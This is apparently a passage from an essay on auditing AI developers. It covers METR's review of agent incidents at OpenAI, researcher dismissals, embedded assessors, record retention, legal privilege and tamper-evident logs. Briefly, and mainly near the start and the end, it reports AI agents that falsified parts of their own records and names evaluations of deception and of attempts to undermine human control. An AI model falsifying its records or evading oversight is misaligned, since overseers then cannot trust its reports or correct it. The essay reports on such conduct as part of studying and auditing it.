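OpenAI chose the dates that METR could examine, 26 June to 13 July. The review excluded earlier incidents during training, as well as OpenAI's own investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat. The Decoder reported that METR had called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, and this review was narrower than that.

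OpenAI could also redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the review. METR said that, apart from redactions it pointed out, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. METR's private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 quotations from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public one. METR did not see OpenAI's separate report on the incident before publication, so it could not check it.

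The review was still more than a formality. After METR noted in its second draft that its data were incomplete, OpenAI invited the team back and gave it a fuller set of transcripts. METR also disclosed that a small part of the agents' activity was missing from its data, and that there was so much to read that it had to leave much of the analysis to AI systems that were often unreliable. Because METR published these limits, readers can judge how far to trust the review, which they couldn't do with PwC's assessments of Facebook.

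### Three dismissals at OpenAI

METR's main technical contact at OpenAI was Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher. On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed him and two colleagues, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Balesni had also worked on the Hugging Face investigation.

OpenAI accused the three researchers of mishandling sensitive information. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct that clearly violated its policies, but it gave no specific reasons and did not connect the dismissals to METR (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). It also said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

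Korbak said OpenAI had told him verbally that it was dismissing him because of how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, added that Korbak had tried to follow policies that OpenAI was still developing during the investigation. The letter also defended Balesni, who had been discussing industry-wide commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. It said he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it and had believed that senior colleagues supported the work.

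Wang said the reason OpenAI gave for firing her was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her that access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked, and she then opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes. Only Korbak reported being told that METR was the issue, so the claim that OpenAI fired all three for talking to METR goes beyond what they say the company told them.

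The two sides disagree about whether a clear rule existed. OpenAI could publish the rule, its adoption date and the messages it believes broke the rule. It may have good reasons not to, including the privacy of former staff and the confidentiality of the investigation, so its silence is only weak evidence against it. Both sides could be partly right if OpenAI had a clear general policy on secrets but no settled rule for sharing information with an investigator it had invited in.

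The dispute matters to auditors because they need employees to speak freely. An engineer who believes that a colleague lost his job for how he spoke to a reviewer may answer questions cautiously, even if that belief is wrong. Illinois's Act forbids retaliation against safety staff who report certain dangers or violations to the state, federal authorities or responsible people inside the company. It doesn't list the independent auditor, and it is unclear whether other whistleblower laws would protect staff who report to the auditor.

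### The embedded assessors

The dismissed researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their departure to end its work with METR or to restrict outside auditors. On 12 September Sam Altman had promised independent evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI denied abandoning its safety commitment.

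METR kept its place when OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named it on 16 November as one of four organisations that would work inside the company, with Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. The assessments cover model alignment (whether models do what their developers intend), safeguards and monitoring. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month study, by a team of six, of whether models try to undermine human control. OpenAI agreed that Apollo could publicly explain the limits on its work.

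Many safety researchers told NPR that the programme fell far short of the promise (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but agreed that they would not have employee-level access. The assessors may learn a lot about how OpenAI's models behave, but the published plans don't mention checking whether the company's safety committees approved each release. That check would require fewer people and much less sensitive material.

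Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay makes sense for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but less sense for a missing approval, which nobody can fix after the release. The delay would also give staff time to produce paperwork that looks like an approval.

### Objections to auditing developers

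Developers in Illinois will choose and pay their own auditors, as Facebook did, and the ban on tying auditors' pay to the result won't stop them from worrying about next year's contract. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms to stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors, and call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. Illinois will already charge large developers for the cost of running the Act, so it could collect auditors' fees the same way and assign the auditors itself, much as researchers did with the factories in Gujarat.

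An auditor that charges no fee may still depend on the developer. METR took no payment for the Hugging Face review, although it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000. It acknowledged that it depends on good relationships with developers, and that fear of discouraging them from inviting outsiders in again had affected some of its decisions about wording and redactions, but it stood by its conclusions. An auditor with a legal right of access would have less reason to worry about being invited back.

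Few people know enough about frontier models to audit them, and many of those people work or have worked for developers. Balesni helped found Apollo before he joined OpenAI, and Wang came from Britain's AI Security Institute. Long cooling-off periods between such jobs would make auditors more independent but scarcer. The shortage is less serious for governance audits, because an experienced financial auditor could run most of the approval test with help from one engineer who understands the deployment system. Judging whether the board asked the right questions about a model would still take a specialist.

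Any visitor with access to a model could steal it or leak its secrets, but an auditor needs only the model's hash and the deployment records for the approval test. Security rules can also damage an audit. If the developer forbids an auditor to take notes or keep copies, she would struggle to document her work well enough for anyone to check it. The developer could instead store her notes on its premises under a seal that only she and the regulator could open.

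The last objection is that an audit of a fast-changing system soon goes out of date. A report finished in March is weak evidence about a model that engineers retrain in April. Brundage and colleagues propose that findings expire when the facts behind them change, with new reviews after major releases or serious incidents and automatic monitoring in between. A developer could enforce board approval through its deployment system, which would block the release of any version without the board's digital signature. The auditor would try to get an unsigned model through, find out who can override the block, and read the record of every override.

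## How firms change their record-keeping in response

An auditor can learn from a log of overrides only while staff record them honestly. People who expect an auditor, a shareholder or a jury to read their records may write less or move the conversation elsewhere, as Google's employees did when they switched to auto-deleting chats. In the earlier formula, this lowers d, the chance that a real event leaves a record, so a missing record becomes weaker evidence about whether the event happened.

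### Studying fewer harms

In March 2026, two juries decided against Meta after seeing its own research. New Mexico had accused the company of telling the public that its platforms were safe while knowing that they facilitated child sexual exploitation, as Hendrix reports in *New Mexico Court Orders Meta to Establish $567 Million Fund* (2026). Jurors in Santa Fe saw internal messages and reports about child safety, and heard from executives, engineers and whistleblowers who had left the company, according to CBS News. The trial lasted nearly seven weeks, and the jury deliberated for less than a day. It found 75,000 violations and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, or $375 million, according to the New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026). In August the judge ruled that the platforms were also a public nuisance and ordered a $567 million fund to repair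 the harm.

The Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent and awarded $6 million to a woman who said addictive features had harmed her mental health (Bloomberg Government's *Social Media Verdicts Spur Online Product Safety Reassessments*). Jurors concluded that executives knew Instagram and YouTube were addictive and failed to protect their youngest users (Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial*, 2026). Both companies said they would appeal (Bloomberg Government's *Meta, Google Risk Big Tobacco-Like Fallout After Addiction Trial*).

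Meta had hired social scientists more than a decade earlier to study how its services affected users. *Meta's court losses spell potential trouble for AI research, consumer safety* (Currier, 2026) excerpts a CNBC article in which Brian Boland, a former Facebook executive who testified in both trials, said their findings seemed to contradict the company's public image. The research included surveys about teenagers' harmful experiences on Instagram. Although it was only part of the evidence, a company that had never asked teenagers about those experiences would have had less to explain.

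Some observers therefore predict that AI developers will study harm to users less, as Eberly reports in *Meta's Court Losses Put AI Governance Under New Pressure*. By contrast, Amy Mushahwar, a lawyer at Lowenstein Sandler, told Bloomberg Government that companies, including those making generative AI, need "the engineering pipelines to prove the policies" and should measure how well their safety programmes work.

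There is much less evidence that firms have cut such research. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined papers that five AI companies and six universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. Only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with high-stakes questions about products in use, such as persuasion, misinformation and medical advice. The share was only 6% for the universities, which don't sell chatbots, so fear of lawsuits cannot be the whole explanation. Academics also lack the companies' data on users. The study period ended a year before the verdicts, and the study counted only published papers, so it would have missed internal research like Meta's.

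Firms still have an incentive to stop looking for harm. Suppose a chatbot feature has a 20% chance of harming teenagers. If it does, lawsuits will cost the developer $50 million if it never studied the feature, or $150 million if it found the harm and did nothing. Fixing the feature costs $80 million, so a developer that finds the harm will fix it. Skipping the study therefore costs $10 million on average (20% of $50 million), whereas doing it costs $16 million (20% of $80 million) plus the price of the study. Now suppose a law requires the study and raises the cost of unexamined harm to $100 million. Skipping the study then costs $20 million on average, while doing a $1 million study costs $17 million in total.

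Another remedy is to let outsiders do the research. Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay about $17 billion to settle claims by 47 states and several other jurisdictions, and a judge approved the deal on the 26th (Mealey's, *Judge Approves $17B Settlement In Meta Social Media Addiction MDL* (2026)). Bracy reports that Meta will also create an independent research foundation and give it data from users who consent (*Meta, US attorneys general reach multibillion dollar settlement*). The foundation's researchers should have less reason than Meta's own to avoid unfavorable findings, but the teenagers who consent may differ from those who don't.

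### Giving findings orally

While WilmerHale was reviewing Sam Altman's dismissal from OpenAI, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probe Is WilmerHale Test After College President Debacle* listed whether there would be a written report among the open questions. The law firm reportedly never wrote one. OpenAI's public summary mentions only that WilmerHale briefed a special board committee several times.

According to the summary, WilmerHale found that the old board had accurately stated its reasons for dismissing Altman and had the right to do so. It also found that the board had acted "without a full inquiry" and without letting him answer its concerns, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal". In response, OpenAI's new board expressed full confidence in Altman, reinstated him as a director, and adopted new governance guidelines and a stricter conflict-of-interest policy.

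Gerut (2024) notes in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* that the summary attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust but did not explain what had caused it. Readers therefore cannot tell whether WilmerHale looked for the missing GPT-4 approvals, or what it concluded about them.

Jason de Bretteville, a lawyer who advises boards, told Bloomberg Law that boards favour law-firm investigations because privilege protects what they find. Privilege would normally protect a written report too, but the report can leak, and a later board can choose to give it to a regulator. An oral briefing may leave only the listeners' notes and memories. If the company has shareholders, they also have no board paper to inspect under Section 220. Boards can have legitimate reasons to avoid a written report, such as protecting colleagues who spoke in confidence.

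A board that wants a lasting record can ask for one when it hires the investigator. It could require a signed report that lists each question, the answer and the evidence, much as Illinois will require of AI auditors. The report could stay confidential but remain available to later boards.

### Sending research through lawyers

A company can also involve lawyers in sensitive research and then claim privilege over the lawyers' communications about it. The crime-fraud exception limits this tactic by removing privilege from communications in which a client seeks a lawyer's help with a crime or fraud. Under the District of Columbia's test, a judge needs probable cause to believe that the client consulted the lawyer for that purpose and misused the advice.

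The District of Columbia sued Meta in 2023. In discovery, Meta produced four documents, then demanded them back as privileged. Judge Yvonne Williams read them privately and ruled against Meta in October 2025. The D.C. Superior Court's *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege* describes messages in which researchers discussed lawyers' advice. In two documents, the advice was to remove findings that showed Meta knew teenagers were developmentally vulnerable, because government investigators could use them. The third concerned lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research into harm to teenagers' mental health, and the fourth concerned a planned presentation to executives about teenagers' exposure to harmful content. All four were written after related lawsuits had begun.

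Williams rejected the District's argument that Meta had waived privilege when an executive publicly denied burying research. But she found probable cause that Meta had sought and followed advice to obscure its liability, though she did not decide whether it had acted on that advice. She held that the crime-fraud exception covers misconduct "fundamentally inconsistent with the basic premises of the adversary system", even if it is not strictly a crime or fraud. Meta replied that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*.

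Williams refused to reconsider and accused Meta of "sleight of hand" in recharacterising the messages (Curley (2026), in *Meta Can't Revisit Order Blocking Clawback Of Attorney Docs*). In July 2026 the District's appeals court declined to intervene, finding no "adequate basis for mandamus relief", which is an exceptional order to a lower court (Mealey's *D.C. Panel Denies Mandamus Petition Concerning Crime-Fraud Exception* (2026)). According to a summary by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which supported Meta, the appeals court found no clear and indisputable error, so it did not necessarily agree with Williams.

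Federal judges in California have ruled the other way. In January 2026, a judge held that the crime-fraud exception did not cover certain documents about Meta's research on young users (Field, *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row*, 2026). The judge found that Meta had not sought to destroy evidence and let it keep some communications confidential if it produced complete versions of the edited documents (Yuan, *Meta didn't engage in evidence destruction in social media case*, 2026). In May, Magistrate Judge Peter Kang protected messages from in-house lawyers who had urged changes to a slide deck, but ordered Meta to produce the original deck (Daily Journal, *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL*, 2026).

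The federal compromise gives plaintiffs much of what they need, because they can compare the first draft with the last and see what was removed without reading the lawyer's advice. A court could treat a safety panel's draft findings the same way. But if a lawyer stops a study before it starts, there are no drafts to compare, and the advice may be the only evidence.

Lawyers also have good reasons to edit research, such as correcting a claim that a survey "proves" harm when it only found a correlation. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Coalition Amicus Brief* cites a guide for company lawyers called *Ten Steps to Avoid Creating the Internal Document from Hell*. If companies lost legal privilege because of routine editing, they might keep lawyers away from safety research, including lawyers who would have told them to report a danger.

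The exception also depends on when a document was created. In an authors' lawsuit over Meta's AI training, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2025) refused to apply it to a document that Meta created after the alleged crime.

More commonly, companies claim privilege too often. Plaintiffs in the federal social media cases complained that, months after discovery closed, Meta had produced more than 73,841 documents it no longer claimed were privileged (Atkins (2026), in *Meta To Face Sanctions Bid Over Addiction MDL Privilege Log*). In September 2026, lawyers for injured users asked for a special master, a neutral person appointed by the court, to vet Meta's claims, according to Law360's *In re* case page. A special master could read a random sample of the withheld documents and estimate how many claims were wrong.

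### Paperwork for show

A company can also produce more paperwork without doing more of the work it documents. Hospitals in Ontario adopted surgical safety checklists and reported almost complete compliance. In a 2014 study, David Urbach and colleagues compared deaths at 101 of these hospitals before and after the change and found no significant fall. Staff may have ticked boxes without carrying out the steps, or the checklist may help less than earlier studies had suggested, and the compliance figures don't distinguish between the two.

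An auditor could test a developer's safety panel by submitting a release request with results from the wrong version of the model and seeing whether anyone notices. Airport security systems test screeners in a similar way, by adding images of fake weapons to X-rays of real bags. If the panel approved seven out of ten faulty requests, its tidy files would be poor evidence of careful review. Someone outside the panel would need to know about the test and stop any faulty release the panel approved.

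### Records that software makes by default

Companies now also keep records that software generates automatically. Patrick Meson notes on the CLS Blue Sky Blog that a meeting once left only approved minutes, but one with an AI note-taker can leave a recording, a transcript, a summary, a list of tasks and several drafts.

Chatbot conversations also leave records, and courts have ordered people to hand them over. In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), Judge Jed Rakoff ruled that an executive accused of fraud could not claim privilege over documents he had prepared with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, and then sent to his lawyers. According to *Your AI Prompts Aren't 'Thinking'* (Cox and Dabdoub, 2026), one reason was that users' input was not confidential under Claude's privacy policy. Meson points out that other courts have held that using AI does not by itself remove protection from material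 prepared for litigation.

Automatic records make it easier to check a claim of approval, because an empty search means more when most real approvals leave a transcript.

They also give companies a reason to delete. Meson advises turning note-takers off by default in board and legal meetings, and deleting transcripts and prompt logs on a fixed schedule unless the company has a duty to keep them. If a safety panel did this, a search that found nothing would again mean little. He has a fair reason for this advice, since transcripts can attribute statements to people who never adopted them. His alternative would suit a safety panel better. A named person checks the AI's summary and formally adopts it as the record, and the rest is deleted on schedule. That person could still leave out an awkward objection, so other members should be able to see and correct the summary before the transcript is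 deleted.

Test logs raise a related problem because a company can present only the results that help it. In *Concord v. Anthropic* (2025), a copyright suit by music publishers, a court held that a party using AI tests as evidence must also produce its unsuccessful attempts. The court compared the successes to a numerator and said the other side was "entitled to discover the denominator". By the same reasoning, a developer that told a court its model had refused 98 of 100 dangerous requests might have to hand over all the other tests its witnesses had run.

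### Rules about what to write

American financial firms must keep their business communications, but many of their staff moved conversations to personal phones and messaging apps. Meson puts the resulting penalties at more than $2 billion since 2021. Regulators could punish firms for the missing messages without proving what the messages contained. Rule 37(e) does not let an opponent in a lawsuit obtain sanctions merely because messages are missing.

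A similar rule for AI developers should be short and specific, because staff can satisfy a vague duty to "document safety" with pages of reassuring text. For each release, the rule could require a record of the model's hash, every test result including failures, the names of those who decided on the release, any dissent and the reason for any exemption. Even a precise rule won't make people write down their real reasons, but outsiders would know which records should exist.

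The rule must also specify how long to keep records. When a door plug flew off a Boeing jet in January 2024, the cockpit voice recorder kept only the last two hours of sound. Nobody switched it off in time, so it recorded over the audio of the accident. Congress responded by requiring recorders to keep 25 hours.

### Protected safety reports

Pilots accept a microphone in the cockpit partly because American law restricts the publication of the recordings and their use in court. Voluntary reports get similar protection. Since 1976, pilots and others have been able to report their mistakes to NASA, which removes their names. The aviation regulator does not use the reports to punish them, unless the reports involve crimes or accidents. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty for it. NASA runs the system because pilots were reluctant to confess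 to their own regulator.

A 2005 US law lets hospitals send analyses of medical errors to patient safety organisations without having to produce those analyses in most lawsuits, but patients can still obtain their own medical records.

Developers could report near misses to an outside body in the same way. But if the protection had covered Meta's studies of teenagers, the New Mexico jurors might never have seen them. A law could keep more evidence available by protecting only the analysis a developer writes for the outside body and leaving the original logs and studies open to discovery. Meta's damaging findings were in its original studies, however, so this narrower protection would do less to reassure a developer that worries its own research will be used against it.

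Protected reporting suits honest mistakes by staff better than an executive's decision to skip a review. It also can't show how often incidents happen, because an unknown number go unreported.

### Whistleblower channels

A whistleblower can describe a decision that nobody wrote down. She can also tell a court where the records are, which may matter more than her opinion of them. The New Mexico jury heard from people who had left Meta, and Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, leaked the company's internal research in 2021.

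OpenAI created an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors after the WilmerHale review. California's SB 53 goes further and requires large developers to offer an anonymous channel to staff who manage catastrophic risks. The developer must send monthly updates to the person who made a report and quarterly updates to its officers and directors. The quarterly updates would give a director in Helen Toner's position a source of information besides the chief executive.

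Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch found in 2020 that American companies with more internal reports had fewer significant lawsuits and lower government fines. Reporting may help companies fix problems early, but staff at well-run companies may also be more willing to report. The number of reports is therefore hard to interpret, and a hotline that receives none is not by itself evidence that a company has few problems.

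An employee may misunderstand what she saw or know only part of a decision. An anonymous channel offers limited protection if only three people attended the meeting she describes, and OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers may have made others wary of reporting. A report to an outside body, such as a regulator, can be harder for managers to suppress, and that body can ask for the records the report mentions.

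### Tamper-evident logs

A witness may remember that a review panel refused a model, while the file now shows an approval. A tamper-evident log can reveal whether someone changed the file. Each entry includes a hash of the previous entry, so changing an early entry changes every hash that follows.

| Entry | Text | Hash of the entry before | Original hash | Hash after someone rewrites entry 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
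| 1 | 3 March: panel refused version 4.1 | None | a41c | e5f0 |
| 2 | 5 March: engineers strengthened the filter | a41c | 09be | 3c18 |
| 3 | 6 March: panel approved version 4.2 | 09be | 77d2 | b960 |

On 6 March, the developer sends the latest hash, 77d2, to a regulator. In May, an employee changes "refused" to "approved" in entry 1, whose hash becomes e5f0. Entry 2 still contains entry 1's old hash, a41c, so anyone who checks the log will see the mismatch.

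The employee can hide the mismatch by putting e5f0 into entry 2, which changes that entry's hash to 3c18. She then has to put 3c18 into entry 3, whose hash becomes b960. The log is now internally consistent, but its last hash no longer matches the regulator's 77d2. If the developer had held the only copy of 77d2, she could have replaced that too and left no sign of the change.

The regulator can hold the hash without seeing the log, so the developer gives away no secrets. Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta proposed linking records with hashes in 1991. Their company, Surety, later published a hash every week in The New York Times, where no customer could alter it.

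The regulator's hash protects only what was in the log when the developer sent the hash. If the developer sends one a month, staff have up to a month to rewrite new entries, so a daily hash is better. If the log no longer matches the hash, the regulator knows only that something changed, and needs an older copy to find out what the entry said before.

The log can also record the hash of a longer document, such as a transcript, without storing its text. If the developer later deletes the transcript on schedule, the log entry remains, so an outsider can still tell that the transcript existed, which is often the hardest thing to prove about a missing record.

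None of this shows that an entry was true. If someone writes on 6 March that the panel approved version 4.2 when the panel never met, the log preserves that false entry unchanged. The agents that METR caught falsifying parts of their own records could have put the same falsehoods into a correctly linked log.

The hashes also cannot show that staff logged every event. If the panel refuses a model and nobody records it, the chain has no broken link. Web browsers address a similar gap by rejecting many website certificates that lack proof of an entry in a public log. A cloud company could likewise refuse to run any model version whose hash was missing from the developer's log. The developer would then have to log every model it ran there, but it could still run unlogged models on its own computers.
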